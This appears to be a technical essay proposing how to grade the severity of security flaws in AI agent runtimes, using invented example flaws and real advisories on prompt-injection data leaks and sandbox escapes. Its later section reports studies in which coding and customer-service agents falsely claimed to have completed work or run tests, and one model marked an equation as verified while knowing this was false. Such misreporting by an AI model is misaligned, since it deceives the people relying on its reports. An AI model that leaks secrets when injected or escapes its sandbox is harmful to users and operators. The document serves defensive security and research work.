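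*The Rise of Agentic App Violations* (Hall, 2026) sorts flaws by effect into unauthorised reading, writing and execution, and asks researchers to identify the permission boundary that should have stopped the effect. These categories help researchers write clear reports, but they are too broad to set a severity level on their own, because a forged test receipt and a support ticket with the wrong priority are both unauthorised writes.

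To find the right cell, a grader has to consider harm beyond the first failed check. Under Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for Windows*, a flaw that can combine with intended behaviour to do greater harm is graded by that greater harm. This rule suits agents such as the example assistant, which is supposed to read mail and send replies. If a key enters its context, the assistant may send it to a stranger in an ordinary reply. If the researcher can show the assistant sending that reply, the flaw moves from high to critical.

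### When to lower the level

Microsoft's rubrics differ on user interaction. Its *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* covers prompt injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf. Such a flaw is critical if the victim does nothing and important, the next level down, if the victim has to click even once. In the Windows classification, clicking a link, previewing an email or opening a file without a warning is normal use and does not lower a critical grade, but typing in a web address or clicking through a decision dialog can.

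Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* takes a similar view to the Windows classification. A need for unusual user interaction normally lowers severity by one level. If a realistic user could not be convinced to perform the action, Chromium generally treats the problem as an ordinary bug.

The proposed rule follows the Windows and Chromium practice. Asking the assistant to check new mail, or opening a link, is ordinary use and does not lower the grade. The grade drops one level if the victim must do something unusual, such as overriding a specific warning to install an unknown extension. If an approval window shows the exact action and the developer approves it, the authority invariant holds. If the window misdescribes the action, the developer's click is part of the flaw and does not lower the grade. Microsoft's Windows classification is more lenient, because a prompt can reduce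 a client flaw to "important" however likely users are to click through it. That would be too lenient for an agent that asks for approval many times a day.

Chromium and Microsoft treat prior access differently. Chromium rates an escape from the renderer, the sandboxed process that displays web pages, as high rather than critical because the attacker must first compromise the renderer, usually through another bug. The result is as bad as that of a critical flaw, so Chromium rates the complete chain critical and each bug in it lower. Microsoft rates a flaw critical if it lets an attacker in a guest virtual machine run code on the host.

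An agent's sandbox is more like the guest machine than the renderer. It exists to run code that the model has written or fetched, and a hostile email may influence that code, so an attacker may not need a second bug to get hostile code into the sandbox. Under the proposed rule, a grade drops one level only if the attacker first needs a separate flaw, or access that the boundary was never meant to contain. A finding fails the triage test if the attacker already has the power it would give them.

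Needing a low-privileged account to exploit a flaw doesn't lower its grade if the boundary exists to contain such accounts. Microsoft is more lenient here too, rating arbitrary file writing on Windows servers critical for an anonymous remote attacker but important for one who has logged in. OpenClaw's maintainers came closer to the proposed rule when a flaw let logged-in attackers read any file on the gateway's host machine. According to GitLab's record of the advisory, they kept the grade at high because of the impact, despite the login requirement.

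Under an earlier revision of Chromium's guidelines, a bug's severity could drop by one or more levels if the bug required a non-default feature or command-line flag. The current guidelines keep severity separate from priority by giving such a bug a normal severity grade plus a label showing that it can't affect Chrome users by default. The label exempts the bug from the usual deadlines, but the team is expected to fix it before turning the feature on for everyone.

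The proposed scheme does the same. A maintainer can publish "critical with remote access enabled, default installation unaffected" instead of averaging the two into "medium". They can lower the grade for the affected configuration only if its other protections reduce the harm. Some projects exclude some configurations entirely. Nyx Agent's *Security Policy*, for example, excludes problems that arise only because someone deliberately weakened the local settings. That is fair when a user has ignored a clear warning, but less so when the vendor ships the weaker setting, as OpenClaw does by leaving the sandbox off by default.

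The scheme also needs a minimum severity. In Microsoft's ratings for Windows, user interaction cannot lower an elevation of privilege below "important". In this scheme, reductions may add up, but a flaw that breaks an invariant never falls below "medium".

### Three sample flaws

Three invented flaws show how the table works. All affect the example assistant in its default configuration.

In Flaw A, an incoming email makes the agent reply with a working API key for the model provider. The orchestrator should have removed the key from the context but missed it. The sender has exchanged mail with the developer before, so the policy allows the reply without approval, and the attack needs no action from the developer. The policy permitted the reply, so the authority invariant holds, but the flaw is critical because a secret has reached an outsider. The earlier correspondence doesn't count as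 prior access that lowers the grade, because one answer from the developer is enough to make someone a correspondent.

In Flaw B, a low-privileged user's tool call writes to the host. The developer has given a colleague an account that may only run tests in the container, but a call from that account changes files elsewhere on the laptop. Although no secret has leaked yet, NVIDIA warns that a malicious program in the right folder can give an attacker lasting access. The flaw stays critical because the sandbox was supposed to contain this account.

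In Flaw C, a code formatter forges a receipt for passing tests. The formatter is a low-privileged tool that runs in the container and isn't allowed to run tests or write to the log. No test has run, but the runtime accepts the receipt. The repository requires such a receipt before anyone can merge a change, so untested code becomes ready to merge. The flaw starts at critical because a later check relies on a false record, even though no secret leaks and no code leaves the sandbox.

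### How published rubrics grade them

The published rubrics give different severity levels. They were not written for these exact flaws, so some of the levels below depend on which entry is the closest match.

| Rubric | Flaw A: key sent by email | Flaw B: write to the host | Flaw C: forged test receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed scheme | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Microsoft, AI systems | Critical | No matching entry | No matching entry |
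| Microsoft, Windows | Important | Important | Important |
| Nyx Agent | High | Critical | High |
| ZeroClaw | High, raised to critical | High, raised to critical | No matching entry |

Microsoft's AI classification bases the severity of an injection on its effect. Under the first version, announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, getting text into a prompt was a vulnerability only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, and a manipulated answer that only the attacker saw was out of scope.

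That first version graded the extraction of a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) by how confidential the prompt was. Microsoft no longer considers it a vulnerability. Under the four invariants it isn't one either, unless the prompt contains a token, in which case the grader should grade the exposure of the token. The classification is less consistent about other users' data. Using injection to take this data without a click is critical, but the separate entry for extracting another user's confidential input is only important, so a grader could defend either level for the same leak. The proposed table avoids this because the level depends on where the data ends up, regardless of the attacker's technique.

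Flaws B and C fall outside the AI classification because Microsoft expects graders to use its existing classifications for ordinary software flaws. The Windows classification rates lasting changes to "data used to make trust decisions" as important in a common or default scenario. This entry is useful for Flaw C because a test receipt fits the quoted description well.

Nyx Agent is an early-stage tool that looks for vulnerabilities in applications its user controls. Its maintainers use CVSS 3.1 as a guide and adjust for the project. They rate a sandbox escape during a default run as critical, but token disclosure and forged verifier evidence as high. The policy gives no reason for the difference, but it may be that the tool runs locally against development applications, where the credentials within reach are often less valuable than the machine.

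ZeroClaw's *Security Policy*, for version 0.1 of an open-source agent runtime, defines four severity levels from S0 (critical) to S3 (low). S0 covers active or imminent exploitation with severe impact, such as broad data theft. S1 covers practical, high-impact bypasses of a security boundary. Maintainers treat CVSS as one input. They raise the severity by one level if attackers are already using the flaw or if it affects default configurations that most deployments use. They lower it only if they have documented limits on exploitation and confirmed that other controls work.

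Raising the level for an attack in progress mixes severity with priority. The rule about defaults also raises grades. Flaws A and B start at S1 but become S0 if most people run the default configuration, which shortens the target for releasing a fix from 14 days to seven. ZeroClaw's severity table has no entry for a forged record, although ZeroClaw's *Security* documentation lists a signed log of every tool call as part of the security model. A grader would have to choose between S1 for a broken boundary and S2 for a partial loss of control.

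### Whether all three classes belong at critical

The case for grading secret leakage, sandbox escape and fabricated receipts highest is that each can disable the controls that other grades rely on. A grader might rate an unapproved pull request as high, not critical, because the policy limits what else the agent can do with its token. But an attacker with a copy of that token can contact the service directly, bypassing the policy check and the approval window. A flaw confined to the container may deserve only medium, but that grade is wrong if escape from the container is possible. Fabricated receipts make the record unreliable, so responders may grade an incident by an effect that never occurred or miss one that did.

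Some projects have partly accepted this reasoning. GAAIM, a draft specification for signing and attributing events, reserves its critical rating for flaws that break a core security guarantee, such as signature forgery. But GAAIM is not an agent runtime and has no sandbox. The kernel.chat security policy covers an AI agent and a finance package with a tamper-evident log. It asks reporters to mark flaws in the log's integrity or in approval tokens as high because, it says, such flaws undermine the whole premise of the software, but it does not rate them critical.

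HELIX-CORE's *Security Policy & Trust Model* comes closest to the proposed scheme. The project treats a structural breach as "a critical incident", and its examples include container escape, log tampering and forged identities. The examples don't include secret leakage, and the policy has no lower severity levels. Ardur lists forged receipts, secret leakage and tool use beyond the permitted scope as security issues, but assigns them no severity levels. A search of published project policies found none that rates all three classes as critical, so the proposal goes beyond current practice.

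The main objection is that if too many flaws are graded critical, the level no longer separates the worst flaws from the rest. Microsoft reserves critical in Windows mainly for self-spreading attacks and for compromises that users can't avoid through normal caution. Chromium reserves it for flaws that give an attacker access to the computer with the user's full privileges. Even a complete bypass of the rule that keeps websites from reading one another's data is only high. As a general rule, Chromium's *Chrome OS Security Severity Guidelines* rate a flaw that bypasses a protection domain as high. By that standard, most entries in the proposed table would drop one level.

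Rating too many flaws at the top level also becomes a bigger problem as the number of reports grows. Microsoft said in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) that AI was helping to find more flaws, that it expected larger releases to continue, and that it was not changing its severity criteria. It advised customers to judge flaws by exposure and impact, not by their number. Agent projects already use "critical" quite broadly. For example, OpenClaw's *audit checks* apply it to a state folder that other users of the machine can modify, which is dangerous on a shared server but matters much less on a laptop with one user.

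The class names are too broad to determine severity, as the objection says. "Secret leakage" covers both a production key and an expired test token, and "fabricated receipt" covers a false line in a log that nobody reads. If every such flaw were critical, engineers would learn very little from the grade. The argument about disabled controls supports a critical grade only where a researcher can show that the control has failed. A leaked secret must let a stranger act outside the runtime's checks. Sandboxed code must change something on the host, run there or obtain a usable key. For a fabricated receipt, a person or program must rely on the false record when deciding whether something may proceed. If the researcher can't show this, the flaw starts at high or below.

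The argument is strongest for sandbox escape, because an attacker on the host can often reach the secrets and the log as well. It is weakest for receipts because, in a case like Flaw C, a reviewer might still notice the untested code, and a fresh test run would expose the forgery. A maintainer could therefore reasonably start receipt flaws at high, and both Nyx Agent and the Windows classification support this. Critical is still preferable for Flaw C because the repository used the receipt in place of a fresh test run, which removed the most reliable way to catch the error.

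Before adopting these conditions, a runtime project can test them by regrading its past advisories. If half of them come out critical, the conditions are too loose to help decide what to fix first. Apache Magpie's maintainers checked their threat model in a similar way. They compared it with problems they had already fixed, and narrowed three of its claims so that none of those reports would be closed under it.

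## Grading secret leakage and sandbox escape

Under the proposed scheme, a leaked secret is critical only if it lets a stranger act outside the runtime's checks. The severity level depends on what the secret gives access to, which zone it reached and whether it left the system. How long the secret stays valid and whether anyone can revoke it mainly affect how quickly people have to respond.

### What the secret opens

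The harm from a leaked credential depends on what its holder can do with it. A stranger gains nothing from a token that can only read a public repository, but the leak still breaks an invariant, so it rates medium, the scheme's minimum for a broken invariant. The example assistant's tokens can all do more harm. With the model provider's key, a stranger can run up charges, and with the code host's token, they may be able to change the code. The mail token is probably the most dangerous. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password by email, so anyone who can read the developer's mailbox may be able to take over accounts that the assistant has never used.

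Messaging credentials can be powerful too. One OpenClaw flaw that GitLab lists exposed the token for a Telegram bot, the account an assistant uses to send and receive messages. With that token, an attacker can impersonate the bot and take over its access to Telegram's API. People talking to the assistant could not easily tell that someone else was answering.

A leak's severity should be graded by what an attacker can do with the data, and volume is a poor measure of that. An API key may be only a few dozen characters long, yet leaking it can do more harm than leaking thousands of pages of routine mail. Volume matters later, when a company has to work out how many people to notify.

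### From the context to an attacker

A flaw breaks the first invariant as soon as it puts a token from the secret store into the model's context in readable form, even if no outsider ever sees the token. Its severity starts at high because the model provider has already received the token, and the runtime may have saved it in a transcript that later sessions can read. The severity rises to critical when a researcher shows the token reaching a place where an outsider can read it, such as an email or a comment on a public repository.

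A key in the model's context doesn't always break the invariant. The invariant holds if the runtime gives the model a placeholder and the proxy swaps in the real token, or if a developer pastes a key into a request on purpose. As written, it also holds when the model reads a password in one of the repository's configuration files, because the password was never in the secret store and the policy lets the model read the code. But if the assistant then sends the password to a stranger, the leak does as much harm as one from the store and should get the same grade.

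OpenClaw is designed to keep one such secret, the password to its browser viewer, away from the model. Operators use the viewer to watch the assistant's sandboxed browser. OpenClaw's *Configuration* says the gateway grants access through a one-time link and deliberately leaves that link out of the model's instructions. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* adds that the password is in the link's fragment, which browsers don't send to the server, so it stays out of the server's logs.

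### Lifetime and revocation

Even a leaked token that expires in an hour counts as usable, because an attacker's program can use it within seconds of receiving it. The grade should not drop unless the token had already expired when it leaked or the service accepts it only from the proxy.

Graders also need to distinguish a credential from a copy of it. OpenClaw can run tools on a remote machine over SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. If the operator supplies the login key as text, the runtime writes it to a temporary file with restricted permissions and deletes the file when the session ends. The key still works after that, so anyone who copied it during the session can log in later.

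Being able to revoke a secret doesn't lower the grade of a leak, because nobody revokes a key before learning that it has leaked. It does affect the response afterwards, since responders can replace a token in minutes but can't make private mail secret again once a stranger has read it.

### Leakage through permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations controls which services a runtime may contact, but not whose account on those services receives the data. The example assistant's proxy allows requests to the code host, where anyone can open an account. If a hostile email gets the assistant to post private code to the attacker's repository, the proxy allows the request because the domain is permitted. Permitting file-sharing sites, cloud storage or model providers creates the same problem. In EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that researchers disclosed in 2025, data could also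 leave through trusted domains.

Sending data to an attacker through an allowed domain violates the first invariant, which is about who receives the data, because the developer never agreed to send the attacker anything. The grader can therefore report a missing check, although the vendor may reply that the policy allowed the destination and no check failed. The flaw is high severity if the attacker received private mail or code, and critical if they received a usable token. The vendor has to fix the flaw if the domain was on the allowlist by default. If the customer added the domain, the runtime enforced the customer's rule, and the customer has to narrow it.

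One safeguard is to limit the token to a single repository, so that it can't write to anyone else's. The proxy should also reject credentials it didn't attach, since hostile text might supply a token for the attacker's own account.

Secrets can still leak from a sandbox that has no network access. OpenClaw's containers have no network by default, but its gateway runs on the host and still sends messages. Anything a command prints inside the container returns to the model's context, and the assistant can then send it out through the gateway.

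### The Copilot flaws of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published advisories for three flaws in its AI assistant, Copilot, that could disclose information to an attacker. CVE-2026-26129 and CVE-2026-26164 concern Business Chat, part of the workplace version, M365 Copilot. CVE-2026-33111 was in Copilot Chat for the Edge browser (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft labelled all three "critical".

The CVSS scores are lower than that label suggests. All three flaws score 7.5, which is high but not critical, according to the two Business Chat advisories and OpenCVE's *Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge) Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The flaws were also rated identically on the metrics that determine the score. An attacker could exploit them over the network without an account or any action by the victim. The possible loss of confidential information was serious, but the attacker could not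 alter data or interrupt the service. In each case, the software failed to neutralise text that another part of it could treat as more than plain data.

Microsoft did not publish what information the Business Chat flaws could have exposed, whose it was or how it would have left the service, so customers can't tell what else it would have given access to. The proposed scheme rates the flaws high because the information would have reached someone with no right to it. The rating would rise to critical if a researcher showed that the information included a working credential. That is quite possible in an assistant that reads workplace mail and documents, because employees send each other passwords.

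Microsoft's "critical" label is consistent with its own rules for AI systems, which rate an injection as critical if it takes another user's data without any action by the victim. A Copilot flaw from March 2026, CVE-2026-26133, shows the effect of that condition. The attack required some action by the user and had a CVSS score of 7.1, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw "important", one level below critical. The proposed scheme would start both the March flaw and the May flaws at high, because an ordinary click doesn't lower the grade.

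The severity labels are a poor guide to what customers needed to do. The two Business Chat flaws had higher labels than the March flaw but required no customer action, because Microsoft had already fixed them in its own service when it published them. It recorded no exploitation of either. The March flaw affected older versions of Microsoft's apps for Android and iOS, so users had to update.

### What lies outside the sandbox

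The severity of a sandbox escape depends on what the code can reach afterwards. The table below gives the scheme's starting level for each of five things that may be outside the sandbox.

| What the escaped code reaches | Starting level | What the grader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool's files | High | Whether the two tools were supposed to have separate sandboxes |
| The host user's account | Critical if the code changes files, runs programs or reads usable keys; high if it only reads other private files | Which credentials that account can open |
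| Host administrator rights | Critical | Who else uses the machine |
| A blocked network address | High; critical if a service there hands over a usable key | Which internal services accept requests without a login |
| Other customers' systems | Critical | Whether the provider runs several customers on one machine |

A flaw that gives an attacker administrator rights is graded no higher than one that gives access only to the user's account, because the scheme has no level above critical. The advisory should still mention administrator rights because they affect recovery. If the attacker had only the user's account, replacing that person's credentials and cleaning up their files may be enough. After an administrator-level compromise, the owner usually has to reinstall the machine's operating system and warn everyone who uses it.

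How the operator divided the sandboxes determines whether an attacker has escaped into another tool's files. OpenClaw can create a container for each session, one for each agent (the default) or one for everything. One session reading another's files is an escape if each session has its own container, but not if everything shares a single container, because sessions are then not isolated from one another.

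OpenClaw does not offer its gateway as a boundary between hostile users, so if a hosting company puts two customers on one gateway, an attacker has no boundary to escape. The company still has a serious design problem. If it instead gives each customer a separate gateway and isolates the gateways on a shared machine, it has promised a boundary, and its map needs a zone for other customers, which the example assistant's map lacks. An escape into that zone is critical even if the attacker only reads files, because every customer relies on the separation and none of them can check it.

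### Process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox's strength affects how often escapes happen but not how severe a proven escape is, so a grader shouldn't lower a grade because the sandbox type is strong or raise it because the type is weak. The type still matters because it helps determine where an escaping program ends up.

With process restrictions, the operating system limits what a program may read, write and contact, but the program usually runs under the developer's own account. If a rule has a gap, the program gets that account's access, including any keys in the home folder.

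A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel. An attacker who escapes through a kernel flaw may gain control of the whole machine. Containers can also fail without a kernel flaw, because operators and runtimes make openings in them. According to OpenClaw's documentation, mounted host folders bypass the sandbox's file system. OpenClaw blocks mounts of some especially dangerous paths, such as common credential folders and the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, the container software. Control of that socket usually gives an attacker administrator rights on the host. However, when an operator runs OpenClaw's gateway in a container, the gateway uses the host's socket to start its sandboxes. An attacker who takes over the gateway can then probably take over the host, so a grader should put both in the same zone.

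A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who wants to escape it has to find a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in a channel such as a shared folder. Such escapes are harder but can have worse results, because on a cloud platform the hypervisor may also be running other customers' virtual machines.

The grader has to count only the isolation layers that are running, which may be fewer than the software normally has. For example, OpenClaw runs Chromium inside a container with the browser's own sandbox switched off, because the container lacks the kernel features that sandbox needs. A web page that compromises the browser there has only the container left to escape.

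### When the sandbox is optional

OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default, so its tools run on the host. Even when an operator turns the sandbox on, some conversations may remain outside it. In "non-main" mode, which the documentation uses in its minimal example, group chats run in the sandbox but the main conversation stays on the host. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but says it materially limits access to files and processes.

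A flaw in an optional sandbox affects only the customers who enabled the sandbox. Customers with the default settings can't suffer an escape, but they are no safer, because their tools already have the access that an escape would provide. The maintainer can explain this by publishing "critical with the sandbox enabled; default installations have no sandbox and are not affected by this flaw". Leaving out "have no sandbox" would suggest that the default is secure.

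OpenClaw has an "elevated" setting that lets authorised senders run commands on the host, outside the sandbox. An operator who uses it to run their own command hasn't escaped the sandbox, because the setting permits this. If an unauthorised sender's command runs on the host, a check has failed and the flaw is critical.

Sometimes an operator believes the sandbox is on when it is missing. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Openclaw-Claude-Bridge package* (2026) describes a separate package that connects OpenClaw to Claude. Its developers passed an empty list of allowed tools, apparently to block all tools, but the list didn't restrict anything. Operators who forwarded untrusted prompts "may be relying on a sandbox that does not exist". A tool call might fail, hang or be refused, depending on undocumented defaults, so a grader has to test the installed version. If an outsider's prompt can run a command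 on the host, the flaw is critical. If the software refuses every such call, the invariant still holds, but the setting needs repair before a new release changes the default.

### CVE-2026-44112

OpenShell is one of several sandboxes that OpenClaw operators can use instead of the default Docker containers. It runs tools in a managed environment, often on another machine, and a file system bridge carries file operations between that environment and the host. In OpenShell's default mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the changes back afterwards. By design, sandboxed code can therefore change files on the host, but only inside the workspace.

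In May 2026 the data security company Cyera disclosed a way past that limit. The bridge checked that a file's path was inside the permitted folder before writing the file. Between the check and the write, an attacker could replace part of the path with a symlink that pointed outside the folder. GitHub's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* (2026) explains that OpenClaw now checks the real destination, rejects unsafe symlinks and uses write functions confined to the folder. The project released the fix in version 2026.4.22.

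The flaw's score almost doubled within a week, although its description stayed the same. CVEFeed's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* (2026) records the changes. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE, scored the flaw 5.3 (medium) on 6 May. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 6.3 the next day, and VulnCheck raised its own score to 9.6 (critical) on 13 May. VulnCheck's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* (2026) also gives a lower score of 8.4 (high) under CVSS 4.0, the newer version of the scoring system.

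VulnCheck changed three of its answers. It now considered the attack easy instead of difficult, counted harm beyond the component that contained the flaw, and added a serious effect on availability. The second change is the best supported, since a write outside the sandbox is what makes the flaw an escape. The attack's difficulty depends on how often an attacker wins the race between the check and the write. Code that can keep trying has a good chance of winning eventually, which favours the revised answer. The availability change is plausible because overwriting the wrong file can stop a machine from working, but the project's advisory describes only a redirected write.

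A grader can apply the proposed scheme without settling the dispute about difficulty. The flaw is critical for anyone who uses OpenShell because it lets sandboxed code change files on the host. The attacker must first run code inside the sandbox, but that doesn't lower the grade, because the sandbox is meant to contain such code.

Grading a sandbox escape also requires checking how the attacker got into a position to use it. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists a malicious plugin, a prompt injection and other compromised input as possible starting points. OpenClaw's plugins normally run inside the gateway, so an attacker with a malicious plugin is already outside the sandbox and doesn't need the flaw. Prompt injection is therefore a better basis for the grade.

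The revised score still leaves out part of the harm. VulnCheck records no effect on confidentiality, which is correct for the write itself because writing a file reveals nothing. But Cyera points out that an attacker could use the write to change the configuration or plant a backdoor and keep control of the host. Someone with that control could read the gateway's credentials. Graders make this mistake when they consider only the first effect of an escape and not the credentials an attacker could reach through it. Cyera accounts for this wider harm by advising customers to treat any credential OpenClaw's processes could reach as possibly compromised and to replace it.

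### One chain, four grades

Cyera disclosed three other flaws alongside CVE-2026-44112 and named the four flaws "Claw Chain". The CVSS 3.1 scores in the table are the ones Cyera published.

| Flaw | What the attacker gains | CVSS 3.1 | Proposed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Writes files outside the sandbox's folder | 9.6 | Critical |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reads files outside the sandbox's folder | 7.7 | High; critical if the files include a usable key |
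| CVE-2026-44115 | Runs commands that the approval list should have blocked | 8.8 | Critical on the host; high inside a sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Acts as the gateway's owner | 7.8 | Critical |

CVE-2026-44113 involves the same gap between checking and acting as the write flaw, but it occurs when the bridge reads a file. CVE-2026-44115 let an attacker bypass OpenClaw's list of approved commands by hiding extra instructions to run inside a command that passed the check. CVE-2026-44118 let a program on the same machine set a flag that marked it as the owner, and the gateway accepted the flag without comparing it with the login. OSV's *Owner Context Spoofing via Bearer Token Header* (2026) confirms that the program could then perform operations reserved for the owner. Cyera says these include control of the gateway's configuration, so the flaw belongs at critical.

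The four flaws could share one grade, because an attacker could combine them to steal credentials, take control of the runtime and leave a backdoor. Cyera argues that this combined effect matters more than any single flaw. But it also says that an attacker can use three of them in parallel from the same starting point, so they don't form a strict chain in which each flaw is useless until the previous one has worked. The clearest dependency is in CVE-2026-44118, which requires a valid access token that one of the other flaws might supply.

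Separate grades are also more useful to customers. Both file flaws are in OpenShell, so a company that doesn't use it can't be attacked through them. The descriptions of the other two flaws don't mention OpenShell. If the advisory gave all four a single grade under the heading "sandbox escape", a company without the sandbox might assume it was safe and leave two serious flaws unpatched.

A maintainer can grade each flaw on its own and grade the combination separately, as Chromium's team does. Here the combination is critical. The maintainer should not add the scores together or raise each flaw's grade to match the combination's. The four flaws need only one priority decision, because a single update fixes them all.

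The proposed scheme rates at least two of the four flaws critical in every configuration where they apply, and up to four if the attacker can read keys and run commands on the host. Cyera's scores make only one critical. Critics of a broad top level worry about this kind of inflation, and an honest regrading of OpenClaw's past advisories would have to count it. GitHub's database instead gives a moderate rating to the write flaw, the read flaw in GitHub's *OpenShell FS bridge reads pin and verify the opened file* (2026), and the command flaw in GitHub's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs* (2026). Those ratings seem too low for flaws that defeat a sandbox or an approval check, at least for customers who rely on either one.

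The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ranked two of the flaws in the opposite order to CVSS. It judged the technical impact of the write flaw "partial". It judged that of the command flaw "total", as recorded in VulnCheck's *Shell Expansion Bypass in Unquoted Heredocs via Exec Allowlist* (2026). That ranking is reasonable if the write flaw only lets an attacker alter some files while the command flaw lets them run whatever they like. It is less reasonable if one of those files is a program that the host will run.

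Figures on exposure and exploitation affect a flaw's priority but not what it allows, and they need to be read with care. Cyera found about 65,000 publicly accessible OpenClaw servers through one search engine and about 180,000 through another. A news report linked from CVEFeed gives 245,000, the sum of the two, but the searches probably found many of the same servers. Neither count shows how many used OpenShell. CVEFeed also lists five public exploits for the write flaw, but the repositories it counts include a CVE tracker and a daily news digest. CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 7 May.

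### Counting one flaw under both classes

The read flaw, CVE-2026-44113, fits both the secret leakage and sandbox escape classes. VulnCheck's *Time-of-Check/Time-of-Use Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge* (2026) describes a sandbox bypass, and Cyera notes that the files an attacker can reach include credentials. A grader could record the flaw once under each class, which would make the project appear to have two flaws when one fix is enough. A bounty programme might then pay for the same finding twice.

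The grader should file the flaw under the boundary that failed, here the sandbox, and record the leaked credential as a consequence. The flaw still gets the highest level it qualifies for in the severity table, so choosing one class doesn't hide the worse outcome. If the orchestrator had leaked the same credential by failing to remove it from the context, the flaw would belong under secret leakage, even if someone later used the credential to log in to the host.

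Databases alone can cause the same flaw to be counted twice. GitHub classes the command flaw as an exposure of sensitive information, while VulnCheck classes it as an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. A company that imports both records and sorts them by type could count the flaw once as a leak and again as a failed approval check. GitHub's record has no CVE number, but VulnCheck's includes GitHub's advisory number, which the company can use to match the two before counting.

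## Grading fabricated receipts

A false claim about a tool call may leave no evidence outside the model, whereas a leaked token or a sandbox escape usually leaves some, such as a key in a stranger's inbox or a changed file on the host. If the example assistant tells the developer that it ran the tests and they all passed, the developer can't tell from that claim whether any test ran. The developer needs a record that the model did not write, and a grader also needs to know what that record covers and who could forge it.

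### How often agents misreport their work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 4% misdescribed the agent's actions and 6% misdescribed the outcome of a check. Invented actions may be more common than in this sample, because users are more likely to challenge a feature that doesn't work than a test run that sounds plausible.

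Receipts would not catch most of these errors. In one session, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Receipts for the tests and the push would have been genuine.

Simulated tasks allow a stricter check, because the researcher can inspect the final state of the system. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%, or about 6% of all runs), the agent told the customer that it had completed an action when it had not. The share of failed runs with such a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of the lower rate.

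Coding benchmarks show the same problem in newer models. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed, compared with 73% of the steps they passed. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes four final reports, one from GPT-5.6 Sol, in which agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

Sometimes the runtime causes the false claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models and found that they reported tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The test runtime ended a run as soon as a reply contained a final answer, even if the reply also requested a tool call. The call then never ran, and the answer gave the result the model expected. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool.

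A runtime can also mislead a model by reporting a failed call as successful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that returned nothing usable. Under a typical operator's prompt, the model never invented an answer when the tool returned an error. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, the model gave a dishonest answer 45.3% of the time, usually by presenting a value it did not have. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%.

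Newer models seem to misreport less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The card groups overclaiming with misbehaviour that is mostly low severity. In one of its examples, the model marked an equation in an internal research draft as computed and verified, although it knew that this was false. This case is more serious because other people might have relied on the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure covers every kind of misbehaviour, not just false claims.

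Another model can check these reports if it has good records to check them against. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the session record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Advani had much less success using older models to judge whether a whole task had succeeded, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who can alter the record can mislead even a good detector.

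### ZeroClaw's receipts

ZeroClaw attaches a receipt to a tool's result using a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. ZeroClaw's *Tool Receipts*, part of its documentation, describes the process. When the software starts, it generates a random 256-bit key and holds it in memory. It never writes the key to disk or shows it to the model. After a tool call, it joins four items together and computes the tag with a standard method called HMAC-SHA256:

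`receipt = HMAC-SHA256(key, tool name || arguments || result || time)`

The runtime appends the tag and the time to the tool's result and puts all of it in the model's context. The model can copy the receipt into its reply, but it can't compute a valid one for a call that never ran. To verify a receipt, the runtime recomputes the tag from the call, result and time. If a test run ended with three failures and the model reports none, the tag computed from the reported result will not match the one on the receipt.

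The documentation lists several limits of receipts. The key that verifies a receipt can also create one, so ZeroClaw can't give it to an auditor without also letting the auditor forge receipts. A receipt shows that a call happened but not whether it should have. If the model answers from memory when it should have used a tool, there is no receipt to check. The receipt also omits who requested and approved the action.

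ZeroClaw replaces the key at every restart, after which nobody can verify the old receipts. Responders often restart a system they believe an attacker has compromised, so they could lose the ability to check what the system did. The project plans to add a permanent database of receipts but has no plans to make them verifiable across restarts.

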